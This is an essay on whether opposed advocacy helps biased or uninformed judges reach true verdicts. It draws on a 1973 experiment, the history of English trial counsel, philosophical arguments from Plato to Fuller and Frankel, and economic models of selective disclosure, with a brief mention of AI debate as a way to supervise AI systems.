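# Can Opposed Argument Make Biased Judges Reliable? Theory, Experiments and the Record of the Courts

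## Adversarial procedure and the claim made for it

In an adversarial procedure, opposed parties find and present the evidence and arguments on a disputed question, and a third party decides it. Trials in England, the United States and most other countries with an English legal inheritance work roughly this way. Much of continental Europe and Latin America uses inquisitorial procedure, in which the deciding body, or an official under it, leads the search for evidence and the questioning. Defenders of adversarial procedure have long claimed that it is good at finding the truth. Some make the stronger claim that two partisans arguing opposite sides can get a sound decision out of a judge who knows little about the matter, has little time for it, or favors one side before hearing the case.

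### One stabbing under two procedures

*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) describes an experiment that used an invented criminal case. Adams and Zemp, old friends who have taken to gambling heavily together, meet in a tavern. After some talk, Zemp knocks Adams to the floor and throws something in his direction. Adams stabs Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The law forbids Adams to use more force than he, or a reasonable person in his place, would believe necessary. Whether he broke the law therefore depends a good deal on facts such as how close Zemp was standing and whether he was still coming toward Adams.

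Under an adversarial procedure, the prosecution looks for witnesses who will say that Zemp had backed off, and Adams's lawyer looks for witnesses who will say that he had not. Each side chooses which witnesses to call and questions them first. The other side then cross-examines them, asking hostile questions meant to show that they are mistaken or lying. A professional judge keeps order and rules on what the jury may hear, and the jury decides. If the barman saw the whole fight but neither lawyer expects him to help, the jury will probably never hear from him.

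Suppose the same fight is tried in a court of the German type. The prosecution office has a legal duty to look for facts that clear Adams as well as facts that incriminate him. The trial court, and chiefly its presiding judge, decides what evidence to hear. The presiding judge calls the barman because the file mentions him, and questions him before either lawyer does. Adams's lawyer can ask more questions and propose more witnesses, but he does not run the case. The court then decides the verdict. The weak point is now the presiding judge, whose questions are likely to follow any view of the fight formed while reading the file.

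Real systems mix the two procedures. Lind and his co-authors classed German criminal courts as partly "mixed", because the defence lawyer there is partisan and the prosecutor much less so. France gives some serious or complex cases to an examining judge, who must look for evidence both for and against the accused and who takes no part in the trial, where prosecution and defence argue before other judges. Conversely, in some American traffic tribunals the adjudicator questions the witnesses himself. According to the American Society of Comparative Law's *On the Origins of the Accusatorial/Inquisitorial Divide in Comparative Law*, "accusatorial" and "inquisitorial" first meant two kinds of process within a single legal system, and continental writers began using them to contrast whole systems only in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Comparing two countries is therefore a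 poor way to test the two procedures, because the countries differ in much else.

### How the lawyers came in

The English criminal trial became adversarial quite late. Until the 1730s a person accused of felony, the class of serious crimes, could have no lawyer except to argue points of law. The victim accused, the prisoner answered, and the judge and sometimes the jurors asked questions. William Hawkins defended this rule in a treatise of 1721, writing that an honest defence takes no skill and that guilty people who must speak for themselves often give themselves away. Lemmings (2005), in *Criminal trial procedure in eighteenth-century England*, recounts that bodies such as the Mint and the Post Office began paying lawyers to prosecute, and that a series of scandals revealed thief-takers and crooked solicitors inventing evidence and coaching witnesses to collect the rewards paid for convictions.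 According to Langbein (1999), in *The Prosecutorial Origins of Defence Counsel in the Eighteenth Century*, judges began letting defence counsel examine and cross-examine witnesses in the 1730s. Their reasons are partly conjecture, but most likely they wanted to make trials fairer after these changes had favoured the prosecution. Counsel still could not address the jury on the prisoner's behalf until an Act of 1836, and in 1800 two-thirds of trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, had no lawyers at all. Larson (2023), in *The Origins of Adversary Criminal Trial in America*, argues that some American jurisdictions moved sooner, extending the right to counsel to felony defendants in the first decades of the eighteenth century, by statute or by judicial practice.

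If that reading of the judges' motives is right, they let advocates in to counter perjured and one-sided prosecution evidence. That is a much narrower justification than the claim that opposed argument leads to the truth.

In 2018 AI researchers took up the broader claim. They proposed that two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge who could not work out the answer alone, and they hoped this would let people supervise systems that know more than they do.

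### Judges, advocates and being right

In this report, a "judge" is whoever decides the question of fact, including jurors, panels of professionals, experimental subjects and, in some recent experiments, language models. An advocate is someone assigned or paid to argue one side, whatever they believe. If an advocate would have argued the other side for the same fee, how convinced they sound gives the judge no information.

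The reliability of a procedure is how often its decisions are true over the range of questions put to it. The range needs stating because a court that mostly tries thieves caught with the stolen goods can be right nearly always and still be very unreliable when identification is disputed. Measuring reliability also requires ground truth, meaning an answer known independently of the procedure, against which to score its decisions. The largest obstacle to finding out whether courts get things right is that most trials have no such answer.

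### How a judge can fall short

A judge may not know what a witness saw, or may not understand a surgeon's evidence about the angle of a wound. Or he may be able to understand all the evidence but have only an afternoon for the case. In both situations, an advocate who knows the file can plausibly help by telling him what evidence exists and where to look.

Bias is a harder problem, and it comes in two kinds that people often confuse. Prior bias is an unwarranted leaning before hearing any evidence, as when a judge assumes that men who gamble in taverns are usually guilty. Weighting bias is a habit of giving some kinds of evidence or argument more or less weight than they deserve, as when a judge trusts every police officer too much. More evidence tends to correct prior bias but can make weighting bias worse.

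Evidence can overcome a judge's bias if it is strong enough. By Bayes' rule, each independent piece of evidence multiplies a judge's odds of guilt by the probability of that evidence if Adams is guilty, divided by its probability if he is innocent. Suppose the right starting odds are even, but a biased judge starts at 4 to 1 for guilt. Evidence sixteen times as probable if Adams is innocent moves the biased judge to 1 to 4 and an unbiased judge to 1 to 16, so both acquit. Evidence only twice as probable if he is innocent would leave the biased judge at 2 to 1 for guilt.

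Now suppose the judge starts at even odds but treats every police statement as twice as strong as it is. After one statement his odds are off by a factor of 2, and after ten they are off by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. The error shrinks only if the other side has evidence that he overrates to a similar degree. An advocate who knows the judge's habits will choose evidence to suit those habits.

Either bias can produce systematic error, which recurs in the same direction on the same kind of question. Repeating the judgment or adding more judges with the same bias does not average it out.

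A judge may also have an interest in the outcome, because one verdict would bring him money, promotion or peace and quiet. Argument probably does little about this kind of bias. He may find one side's lawyer entirely convincing and still rule for the other because he gains from it. Opposed advocates can perhaps make such a ruling more embarrassing, but the usual remedy is to find another judge.

### What opposed argument is supposed to do

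Defenders of the adversarial procedure usually expect opposed argument to counter these failings by bringing out more evidence, exposing errors in what people say, and keeping the judge from settling on a conclusion too early.

The claim about evidence is the easiest to test. Lind and his colleagues quote a legal theorist, Freedman, for the view that giving each side a skilled partisan makes it as likely as possible that all the relevant facts will come out. They had 104 first-year law students play the lawyers in the Adams case and buy facts from the experimenter at a rising price. Students told to win for a client bought more facts than students told to help the court, but only when three-quarters of the facts they found went against their client. Pairs of opposed partisans did not pass on more distinct facts than pairs of neutral investigators, but they did change the balance of the evidence.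 A body of evidence that ran 25 to 75 against one party reached the judge as roughly 36 to 64. Lind and his colleagues thought this gave some protection when the first facts found were unrepresentative by chance, but they conceded that when those facts were representative, it makes the stronger case look weaker than it is.

Counsel can expose errors without introducing new evidence. In October 1754 the Old Bailey tried Elizabeth Woodcock for stealing a few shillings from a drunken man in an alehouse. Her counsel undermined the man's testimony, and according to Lemmings, Lord Chief Justice Ryder stopped the case once the prosecution witnesses had finished. In 1790 the barrister William Garrow defended a coachman accused of taking a harness from his former employer. Garrow's questions to the prosecution's witnesses suggested that the harness was a perquisite in place of unpaid wages. He then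 called no witnesses and advised his client to say nothing, and the judge directed an acquittal. These cases show that cross-examination can defeat an accusation, but without ground truth we cannot tell from the acquittals whether the accusations were true.

A judge who hears the police account first may settle on it too early and interpret everything he hears afterwards to fit it. Knowing that an opponent is about to speak gives him some reason to wait. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller relied heavily on this point in a statement on lawyers' duties. He began redrafting the statement in 1954, and according to the Legal History Blog (2023), it appeared in the American Bar Association's journal in December 1958.

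Any of these can work while the others fail. Two lawyers may find eleven witnesses to the fight and properly test none of them. A skilled cross-examiner may discredit the barman when nobody has found the one person who had a clear view. A jury may keep an open mind through two speeches that are both about the wrong evidence. So an experiment that counts the facts reaching the judge doesn't show whether he listened to them, and one that finds judges less biased after hearing both sides doesn't show whether their judgments are closer to the truth.

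### Reasons that have nothing to do with accuracy

People also value adversarial trials for other reasons, which they often give in the same paragraph as the claim about truth. Because Adams may go to prison, one may well think that he is owed someone on his side and a chance to put his own case, even if an official investigator would have reached the same verdict. This is a claim about fairness, so no measurement of reliability could refute it.

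The parties' satisfaction with a procedure is also a poor guide to how it treats the evidence. Parties who have had their say may accept defeat more readily, which helps a court that needs people to obey it. But in the 1973 experiment, partisan students with the weaker case rated a partisan opponent as less fair than a neutral one, even though the judge received a record about equally favourable to their side either way. About 36 per cent of the facts supported them when both lawyers were partisans, and about 33 per cent when the opponent was neutral.

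Then there is protection from the state. The right to silence, the exclusion of evidence that the police obtained unlawfully and a high standard of proof all make it harder to convict. They can cost accuracy. Suppose that a court tries a hundred people, eighty of them guilty, and adopts a rule that saves two innocent defendants from conviction and frees six guilty ones. It now makes four more mistakes than before. Many people would accept that trade, and they may be right to, but the reliability of the court has gone down. (Such protections do not belong to adversarial systems alone. German courts also face the conflict between using all the evidence and refusing what the state should not have obtained.)

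American judges often invoke inquisitorial procedure as an example of what to avoid, and an article summarised in the Harvard Law Review's *Criminal Law Articles* sorts their possible reasons into three kinds. The originalist reason is that the Constitution's provisions on criminal procedure were meant chiefly to guard against inquisitorial methods. The holistic reason appeals to the integrity of the adversary system as a whole. The instrumental reason is that inquisitorial procedure works worse, and it is the only one of the three that could be refuted by measuring the accuracy of verdicts.

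### Where evidence about accuracy comes from

Philosophical argument can identify how opposed argument might lead a judge to the truth or away from it, but it cannot establish how often this happens. Formal models describe advocates and judges mathematically and give exact conditions under which the truth comes out. Those results apply only where the models' assumptions hold, and a judge in a model may well reason better than any juror.

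Controlled experiments can hold the case fixed and change only the procedure, and some of them, including the debates between AI systems, use questions with known answers. But the experiments are artificial. The law students in the Adams case sat in separate cubicles, some with no real opponent, and the study measured what they sent to the judge rather than any verdict. Lind and colleagues warned that they had built "pure" examples of each procedure, and that the findings apply to a real court only to the extent that it resembles one of them. Using questions with known answers raises another concern, since the disputes that most need a judge are often ones where nobody knows the answer.

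Court records cover thousands of cases with real stakes, but they seldom establish whether the verdict was correct, and the records themselves may mislead. Shoemaker (2012), in *Representing the Adversary Criminal Trial*, examined the printed reports of Old Bailey trials, which two historians had used to count defence lawyers. John Beattie found them in no more than 7 per cent of trials in any sampled year before 1782, in 13 per cent that year and in 37 per cent in 1795. Stephen Landsman, who was more willing to infer a lawyer's presence from the text, found at most 14 per cent before 1782, then 26 per cent, and 40 per cent in 1797. A new publisher took over the reports in 1782, so part of the increase may reflect a change in reporting. In some earlier reports, the only trace of a defence lawyer is the prisoner's remark that he leaves his defence to his counsel. If historians cannot be sure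 from these reports whether a lawyer was present, it will be harder still for them to tell whether he improved the verdict.

Reports of single cases are much more detailed. They can trace one mistake from the first police interview to the appeal, and sometimes later evidence establishes what happened. But such cases mostly attract attention because something went wrong, so they can show how a procedure fails without indicating how often it does.

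## Philosophical arguments for and against deciding by contest

People who think that truth comes out of opposition usually start from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which is about opinions that governments or neighbours want to silence and mentions courts only in passing. Mill considers three cases. The unwelcome opinion may be true. It may be false but contain some part of the truth that the accepted opinion leaves out. Or the accepted opinion may be the whole truth, but people who never hear anyone attack it will hold it as a prejudice, without much idea of the reasons for it. Because nobody is infallible, nobody can be sure beforehand which case applies, so it is better to listen.

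So far this only supports letting the other side speak. Mill adds that its arguments should come from people who believe them and will do their utmost to defend them. In his view, a student who learns the opposing arguments from his own teachers, together with the teachers' refutations, has not really engaged with them. This rests on the psychological premise that someone who rejects a view will seldom find the best arguments for it or present them forcefully. The premise seems plausible, though Mill offers no evidence beyond the reader's own experience.

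Hired advocates fit this premise awkwardly, since Adams's lawyer may think that Adams is lying. Perhaps belief matters because it produces effort, and a fee can produce effort too. But a listener also learns from sincere belief that at least one person has examined the view and found it convincing. A lawyer's presence is no such evidence when every party gets a lawyer automatically. Mill was less strict than his remark about believers suggests. He approved of the Catholic Church's practice of hearing a "devil's advocate" against a proposed saint, and he thought that people should invent opponents for any important truth that has none and give them the strongest arguments available.

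There are two larger obstacles to using Mill's argument to defend trials. First, he admits that free discussion often makes partisans more bitter, and expects the benefit to go to the calm and disinterested bystander. A good judge is such a bystander, but a judge who starts at odds of 4 to 1 for guilt, or who trusts every police officer too much, is not. Second, Mill expects a suppressed true opinion to be rediscovered in a later age, not to win on any particular occasion, while the jury in Adams's case has to decide this week.

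### Fuller and the judge who settles too early

Lon Fuller's argument is about trials, and it does not assume an unusually good judge. He gave it in the 1958 statement on lawyers' duties, which he issued with John Randall, and again in a talk called *The Adversary System*. He imagines an arbiter who has to decide a dispute without any advocates, and who must therefore work out each side's best case for himself. Written out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

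1. A judge working alone needs a provisional theory of the case, because without one he cannot tell which testimony is relevant.
2. The provisional theory tends to harden into a conclusion, because he notices what confirms it and pays less attention to what does not.
3. He cannot prevent this by arguing both sides in his own head, since few people can throw themselves into a party's case and then distrust the result.
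4. Two advocates who press different readings of the case keep him from settling on either until he has heard the details.
5. A judge who settles later, with more of the details, is right more often.

Therefore, a judge decides better with opposed advocates than without them. Fuller does not state the premise about being right more often, but he needs it for the conclusion to be about truth.

The premise about needing a provisional theory is close to a conceptual truth, since testimony has to be relevant to something. The other premises are claims about how people think, and experiments could show any of them to be false. Fuller supports them from observation. He says the hardening need not come from laziness or prejudice, and that it happens to conscientious judges who are only trying to bring order to the hearing. In the Adams case, the judge might apply the familiar label "drunken gamblers'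 brawl" and then start to see the distance between the two men as a minor detail.

I expect most readers will find the premise about suspense the weakest, though Fuller's defenders rely on it most. Each advocate wants the judge to side with him at once, so the judge stays in suspense only if the two are about equally persuasive. The prosecution also speaks first, so the judge may already have labelled the case when the defence begins. The argument also does not cover a judge who had made up his mind before anyone spoke, because Fuller is describing conclusions that form during the hearing.

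Opposed argument can also reduce accuracy, because some first impressions are correct. If the judge has classified the case correctly early on, an able opponent may make him less sure of the truth. Lind and colleagues found a similar effect in the presentation of evidence, where opposed partisans made a lopsided set of facts look more even than it was. So Fuller's argument holds only if the gain in cases where the first impression was wrong exceeds the loss in cases where it was right, and that depends on how often first impressions are wrong.

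Fuller also says that adversary presentation seems to be the only effective remedy. To support "only", he would have to compare it with the alternatives. For example, a court could have one official assemble the file and another decide the case, or it could use a panel on which only one judge has read the file.

### A doctor tried by children

The classic objection to deciding by contest appears in Plato's *Gorgias* (translated by Lamb, 1925), where Socrates argues with Callicles, an ambitious Athenian who advises him to give the citizens what they want. Socrates replies that if anyone ever prosecutes him, he will be like a doctor whom a cook accuses before a jury of children. The cook tells the children that the doctor cuts and burns them, starves them and makes them drink bitter medicine, while the cook has always given them plenty of nice things. The doctor could truthfully answer that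 he did it all for their health, but the children would shout him down.

Every fact in the cook's speech is true. The doctor does cut and burn, so no cross-examination will catch the cook in a lie. The children also hear both sides. They judge badly because they give pain and pleasure far too much weight and health almost none, which is an extreme form of weighting bias. The story illustrates the argument that people who do not understand a subject cannot tell good reasons from bad ones by their content, so they go by something else, in this case what they enjoy. An advocate can learn what that is and supply it whether or not he is right, so a contest before such judges rewards the advocate who pleases them.

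Earlier in the dialogue, the rhetoric teacher Gorgias claims with some pride that an orator competing with a doctor for a medical appointment before an assembly would win it. Socrates gets him to agree that this would work only on people who know nothing of medicine. Socrates also remarks that no speaker could teach a large court about such weighty matters in a short time. The objection to such contests therefore already includes both the judges' ignorance and their lack of time.

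The best reply is that the doctor has no advocate. A competent one would ask the cook what became of the children who lived on sweets, and would call as a witness a child who had recovered from a serious illness. The children judging the case could see who had recovered even if they couldn't follow a lecture on medicine. Aristotle argues similarly in his *Rhetoric* that true and just things naturally tend to prevail over their opposites, so the speakers are to blame when a judgment goes wrong. Gorgias's experience also supports this reply, since he says he often persuaded patients to accept surgery or medicine when his brother, a doctor, had failed to, and in those cases he was using rhetoric for the right side.

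This reply works only if the doctor, because he is right, can show the children something that they can recognise and the cook cannot easily imitate. A red light or a scar may well be such a thing. But if some children get better whatever they eat, the cook can call a recovered child too. The jury would then need to understand how to compare groups of patients, which is the sort of thing they could not learn in an afternoon. Plato and Aristotle seem to me to disagree about a matter of fact, and which of them is right probably depends on the question and the audience.

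### Advocates whose duty is to win

Jerome Frank, a judge on an American federal court of appeals, contrasted a "fight" theory of trials with a "truth" theory in *Courts on Trial* (1949). The fight theory holds that courts find the facts best when each side fights as hard as it can. Frank granted that this made some sense, because a partisan may find something that a neutral official would miss. But he thought American courts had carried it much too far, with lawyers coaching their witnesses, making honest but nervous people look like liars, and withholding evidence to surprise the other side. He compared the method to throwing pepper in a surgeon's eyes during an operation. He wanted the government to take some responsibility for getting important evidence before the court, while leaving the parties' lawyers in place.

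Frankel (1975), in *The Search for Truth*, gave the objection its sharpest form, though Marvin Frankel, who had been a federal trial judge in New York for nine years, acknowledged that he was largely following Frank. He starts from the lawyer's duty to win for the client without breaking the law. Often the parties contradict each other about a fact, such as whether a driver ran a red light. One of them must then be wrong, and that party's lawyer has a duty to work against the truth. So for a considerable share of the lawyers trying cases at any one time, truth and victory are incompatible.

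Frankel gives specific examples of how lawyers do this. A lawyer may find it convenient not to listen to his client's tape recordings. He holds strategy sessions on how to phrase a question so that the answer reveals only as much as he wants. He looks for an expert who will agree with him, or makes a truthful witness look shifty. Frankel's oddest example is plea bargaining. The negotiations make sense only if the defendant is guilty, but when they break down over the sentence, the same lawyer goes into court and does everything he can to get an acquittal.

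These points show that one of the two lawyers is often working against the truth. The court may still get the answer right, because the other lawyer is then working for the truth. Frankel therefore needs a further premise, which he supplies when he calls the litigator's devices "equally lethal for heroes and villains". If hostile questioning damages honest witnesses as much as lying ones, the judge can't learn from the contest which are which. But if it damages liars even somewhat more, two lawyers who care only about winning may still help him. Plato and Aristotle differ over much the same question, and Frankel has no measurements to settle it. He acknowledges in a footnote that his general claims rest on introspection, observation, reading and talks with fellow judges.

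He also points out that historians, geographers and doctors look for facts without copying the courts. This is a fair challenge to anyone who calls the adversary method the best one available, but it is weaker than it seems. A historian's sources seldom have much to gain from the historian's conclusions, whereas nearly everyone in court who knows what happened has a reason to slant their account.

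Frankel began his career believing that an active judge could make up for the lawyers' partisanship, but he gradually gave up this belief. An American trial judge has no investigative file and sees the case from what Frankel calls a "peak of Olympian ignorance". A judge who interrupts with questions may expose one side's secrets and never learn of the other's, or pursue an idea that counsel investigated and dropped months ago. The jury will probably read a hint into whatever the judge asks. If Frankel is right, adding a little inquisitorial questioning to an adversarial trial may make it worse, even if a fully inquisitorial trial would be better than either. He admits that Charles Wyzanski, a trial judge he greatly admired, had changed his mind in the opposite direction over the same years.

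Frankel proposed changing the lawyer's duty. Under his draft rule, a lawyer would have to tell the court and the other side about relevant evidence he did not plan to use, prevent untrue statements by his client or witnesses or report those he could not prevent, and question witnesses to bring out the whole truth. The rule exempted legally privileged information, but Frankel thought the confidentiality of what clients tell their lawyers might also need reconsidering.

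Frankel's critics have their best answer on confidentiality. A client will tell his lawyer less if he knows the lawyer may have to disclose it. Frightened people are poor judges of which facts are damaging, so some of what the client holds back would have helped him, and a duty to disclose could leave the court with less evidence than before. Frankel mentions this worry and does not claim to have resolved it. Albert Alschuler agreed with Frankel that truth counts for too little in courtroom procedure but disagreed about the remedy.

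Monroe Freedman objected on different grounds. Freedman (1998), in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, treats the attack on zealous advocacy as an attack on the adversary system itself. He defends that system as a pillar of the constitution, on a level with freedom of speech, because a person's other rights depend on being able to assert them. He may well be right, but his argument is not about accuracy. Many years later, Frankel protested that he had only ever proposed reforming the adversary system, not abolishing it.

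### Money and combat

In *The Origins of Adversary Criminal Trial* (2003), John Langbein names two faults of adversary trial. The combat effect is each side's incentive to suppress and distort evidence. The wealth effect is the advantage of the side that can pay for better lawyers, investigators and experts. Critics often mention them together, but they call for different remedies, and simple arithmetic shows why.

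Suppose that the evidence, fairly presented, makes it twice as likely that Adams acted lawfully as that he did not. Suppose that skilled presentation multiplies the apparent strength of a side's case by six, and mediocre presentation by two. If both lawyers are skilled, the factors cancel and the jury puts the odds at 2 to 1 for Adams. If only the prosecutor is skilled, the odds for Adams become 2 × 2 ÷ 6, or 2 to 3, and the jury leans towards guilt. On these assumptions, distortion does no harm as long as it is equal on both sides, so the remedy is to pay for a skilled lawyer for Adams.

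But equally matched lawyers will still leave out evidence that neither of them wants heard. If the barman's account would embarrass both sides, neither lawyer will call him, and better lawyers will leave him out more reliably. Only someone with a different duty would call him. Equal funding therefore deals with the wealth effect but may leave the combat effect unchanged, or even make it worse.

Defenders of adversarial trials can reply that money matters under every procedure. A rich defendant in Germany can hire his own experts and a better lawyer, while a poor one depends on officials who may be short of time. That is true, but the gap should matter less where the court itself looks for much of the evidence. How much less is an empirical question, as is the general effect of unequal lawyers on verdicts. Taylor, in *Fixing Criminal Justice*, reports that after O. J. Simpson's acquittal trial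 lawyers tended to say the case was untypical because it had a wealthy defendant and a weak judge. He agrees that it was untypical but denies that ordinary trials usually go well, a disagreement that anecdotes cannot settle.

### Is advocacy a kind of inquiry?

The philosopher Susan Haack raises a more basic objection, that an advocate starts with an answer and looks for support, whereas an inquirer starts with a question and follows the evidence. In *Epistemology Legalized*, Haack (2014) takes up a complaint of the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who scorned the idea that opposing biases add up to a way of investigating and thought his country's legal procedure rested on it. Peirce called arguing towards a conclusion fixed in advance "sham reasoning". Haack, as quoted in Reason's *Truth Believer*, says that a sham reasoner "is not really engaged in inquiry at all".

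This seems right about what advocates do, but it counts against trials only if nobody else is inquiring, and the jurors may be. A detective can learn a great deal from two suspects who are both lying, provided he can compare their stories. The division of labour may even help if, as the argumentative theory of reasoning holds, people find faults in other people's arguments much more readily than in their own.

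However, the reply is weaker when the judge can do less. The detective can go back and ask another question, or look for a third witness. A juror in a traditional common-law trial mostly listens, cannot send for another witness, and has to stop when the lawyers stop. So Haack's distinction counts more heavily against a procedure in which the judge only listens than against one in which the judge can also ask questions. But letting judges ask questions is hard to reconcile with Frankel's finding that their questions often did harm, unless they also get a file to prepare from.

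### The same quarrel among philosophers

Philosophers also argue by attack and defence, and some have come to doubt this practice. In *A Paradigm of Philosophy* (1983), Moulton first discusses the habit of treating aggression as a sign of success. She then criticises what she calls the adversary method, which assumes that the best way to evaluate a philosophical position is to expose it to the strongest opposition. She objects to using this method exclusively or nearly so, as the blog post *The Adversarial Method* (2013) makes clear.

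She argues that someone who aims to convince an opponent has to start from what that opponent will grant and make claims that can be judged one at a time. In her view, this tends to exclude questions that have no opponent, including much of what people need help with in practice, such as moral dilemmas and choices under uncertainty. It also tends to exclude large bodies of ideas whose support comes from how the parts fit together. And a position that has survived every attack so far has not been tested against other attacks, and there may be a better position that nobody has proposed.

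Moulton's last two points also apply to courts, though Moulton was not writing about them. The question at a trial is whether Adams is guilty of this charge, and the lawyers have reason to explore only the accounts of the evening that help one side or the other. If the truth helps neither side, the contest provides no natural way to find it.

*Adversarialism in Philosophy*, a defence of the combative style, concedes that the style attracts unpleasant people and can make academic philosophers painful company. The author still values it because philosophy since Socrates has created problems more than it has solved them. That may be a good reason for philosophers to attack each other's arguments, but it is a weaker reason for using contests in court, because a court has to resolve the dispute by the end of the trial.

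Catarina Dutilh Novaes, a philosopher who works on argumentation, gives a better answer to Moulton. She defines adversaries as people who actively pursue interests that cannot both be satisfied, or that conflict by degrees, so that more for one means less for the other. People can therefore oppose each other's claims without being adversaries. In mathematics, when one person offers a proof and another looks for gaps in it, the critic can be helping the author, because both want a sound proof. Dutilh Novaes thinks that much of science works like this at its best, though she recognises that scientists also compete for jobs, money and credit, and that institutions have to keep this competition from spoiling the criticism.

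This defends opposed argument, but it supports the courtroom less than one might hope. Adams wants to stay out of prison and the prosecutor wants a conviction, so they are adversaries in her sense even before they argue. She thinks adversarial argument can be entirely proper where interests already conflict, and that pretending to cooperate may merely hide the conflict and favour the stronger party. But she values argument in such cases as a way to manage the conflict. Her account of how argument finds the truth relies on people who share that aim.

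A court could try to build some of the shared aim into its rules. Frankel's duty of disclosure would do this, and the German prosecutor's duty to look for evidence in the suspect's favour already does. A court could also use opponents who have no stake in the result. Stevens and Cohen (2020), in *Angelic Devil's Advocates and the Forms of Adversariality*, consider devil's advocates who oppose a claim to help the people who hold it. Such an advocate is much more like the critic of a proof than like Adams's lawyer. Paying him according to how often he wins would give him a stake and remove much of that difference.

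### Comparing a practice with its rivals

In most of these arguments, the writer finds a fault in one procedure and recommends another without examining it as closely. The test Alvin Goldman proposes in *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999) avoids this problem. We should judge a practice by how far it moves people towards true beliefs on the questions that interest them, on average across the cases where they might use it, and compare the result with what rival practices would achieve. For a yes-or-no question, he scores a belief by the person's confidence in the true answer: 1 for full confidence in the truth, 0.5 for no opinion, and 0 for full confidence in the falsehood.

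Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge hears ten cases and starts each with 0.5 confidence in the true answer. A contest between advocates raises his confidence to 0.9 in eight cases but lowers it to 0.1 in the other two, where the party in the wrong has a much better lawyer. His average confidence in the true answer is then 0.74. An official inquiry would bring him to 0.7 in all ten cases, so the contest does better on Goldman's measure.

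If we count correct decisions instead, a judge who decides for whichever answer he thinks more likely gets all ten cases right after the inquiry and only eight after the contest. But if all ten defendants are guilty and he may convict only when he puts the probability of guilt at 0.9 or above, he convicts eight after the contest and none after the inquiry. Which procedure does better can therefore depend on the standard of proof and on whether we score the judge's confidence or his verdicts. The average also does not show who suffers from the errors. In the example, both wrong decisions after the contest go against people with worse lawyers, so the error is systematic.

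Goldman's test does not settle how much accuracy a court should give up for fairness or protection from the state. It is also hard to apply in practice, because one must know which verdicts are correct.

### What one would need to find out

The most important premise is that truth is easier to argue for than falsehood before a judge who could not have worked out the answer himself. Aristotle assumed this, and Frankel denied it. One could test it by giving equally able advocates opposite sides of questions with known answers and recording which side wins. The results would need to be separated by type of question, because an advantage in disputes about a red light might not extend to disputes about medicine. They would also need to be separated by type of judge, since the children in Plato's example failed because of what they liked as well as what they didn't know.

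To assess Fuller's argument, it would help to know how often a judge's first impression is wrong and whether hearing an opponent changes wrong impressions more than right ones.

It also matters how well judges allow for the fact that an advocate will say whatever helps his case. A judge who trusts good evidence more than bad has sensitivity, and can learn from partisans. If he simply trusts all their evidence less, he has only scepticism, and will reject good evidence along with bad. It would be useful to know whether hearing a second advocate makes judges more sensitive or only more sceptical, and whether the effect holds when the second advocate is less able than the first.

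## Models of interested parties who choose what evidence to show

Since about 1980, economists have built mathematical models of people who must rely on what interested parties tell them to make a decision. Most of the models below assume that a party may hide evidence but cannot forge it. In these models, a lawyer can choose not to call a witness, but any witness who appears tells the truth. Frank's complaints about coached witnesses suggest that real courts are worse than this, but the assumption lets economists study the selection of evidence separately from lying.

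The usual benchmark is the full-information decision, the one the judge would reach after seeing all the evidence either party holds. It can still be wrong, because the evidence may be misleading or the judge may misread it.

### Why a seller shows a mediocre certificate

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and earns more when the buyer buys more. He can conceal any of the data but cannot misreport it. Milgrom proves that if the buyer reasons well enough, the salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase, including the bad news.

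Suppose that used cars have inspection ratings from 1 to 5, all equally common, and that each seller can show or withhold his car's certificate. If buyers assumed that a car without a certificate was average, they would value it at 3. Sellers of cars rated 4 and 5 would then show their certificates. The remaining cars would have an average rating of 2, so sellers of cars rated 3 would gain by showing theirs. That would lower the average to 1.5, and sellers of cars rated 2 would show theirs as well. Only cars rated 1 would be left, so buyers would be right to assume that any car without a certificate has the lowest rating. Economists call this process unravelling.

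Milgrom's proof works without the rounds. The salesman could always disclose everything, so whatever he discloses must leave the buyer with at least as high an opinion of the product as full disclosure would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy cannot overrate products on average. Since the buyer's opinion is never too low and is right on average, it is never too high. He therefore ends up with the opinion he would have had after seeing all the data.

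So a single partisan can be enough without an opponent, but only if the buyer knows what the salesman wants and can tell when he is holding something back. Milgrom acknowledges that the second requirement is extreme, since it means the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," which a jury can rarely do. If Adams's lawyer calls nobody to say how far away Zemp was standing, the jury does not know whether he found a damaging witness or whether nobody saw. If jurors assumed the worst from his silence, they would convict innocent people who had no evidence to show. Milgrom suggests treating the amount of data as something the buyer cannot verify, but he does not develop the idea. American criminal courts forbid jurors to assume the worst in one important case, by telling them not to hold it against a defendant if he refuses to testify.

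Lack of time also prevents full disclosure. When the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's observations, Milgrom's model has an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither party gains by changing alone) in which the salesman fills the available time with the most favorable ones. The buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one he has heard, so he isn't fooled, but he knows less than he would with more time.

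### When an opponent can replace suspicion

Few jurors reason like the buyer in Milgrom's model. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) ask whether competition between the parties can make up for this. They find that competition may be unnecessary if the judge is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. If he lacks these advantages, competition is not enough in general, but it can be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

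The result for a naive judge, who takes whatever he hears at face value, needs roughly these conditions:

1. Nobody can forge evidence.
2. The parties know all the relevant facts, and each can prove them to the judge.
3. For every other decision that the judge might make, at least one party would prefer the full-information decision.
4. The judge would reach the full-information decision if somebody showed him everything.

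Suppose the judge is about to make some other decision. By the third condition, one of the parties would do better under the full-information decision. That party can bring about that decision by proving all the facts, so it will. The full-information decision is therefore the only stable outcome, even though the judge never considers why the parties disclose what they do. The same argument works when the judge aims to advance the parties' own welfare, because any departure from the best decision then leaves at least one of them worse off.

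The third condition shows why having several speakers is not enough. Two companies that sell similar drugs compete for customers, but neither gains by mentioning liver damage that both drugs cause. In a trial with only two possible verdicts, however, any fact that would change the verdict must help one side. This limits Langbein's combat effect somewhat. Both lawyers in the Adams case may still not call the barman, because they misjudge what he would say or because he would reveal something about the gambling that both men want to keep quiet. But if both lawyers know that his account would change the verdict, and care only about the verdict, one of them will call him.

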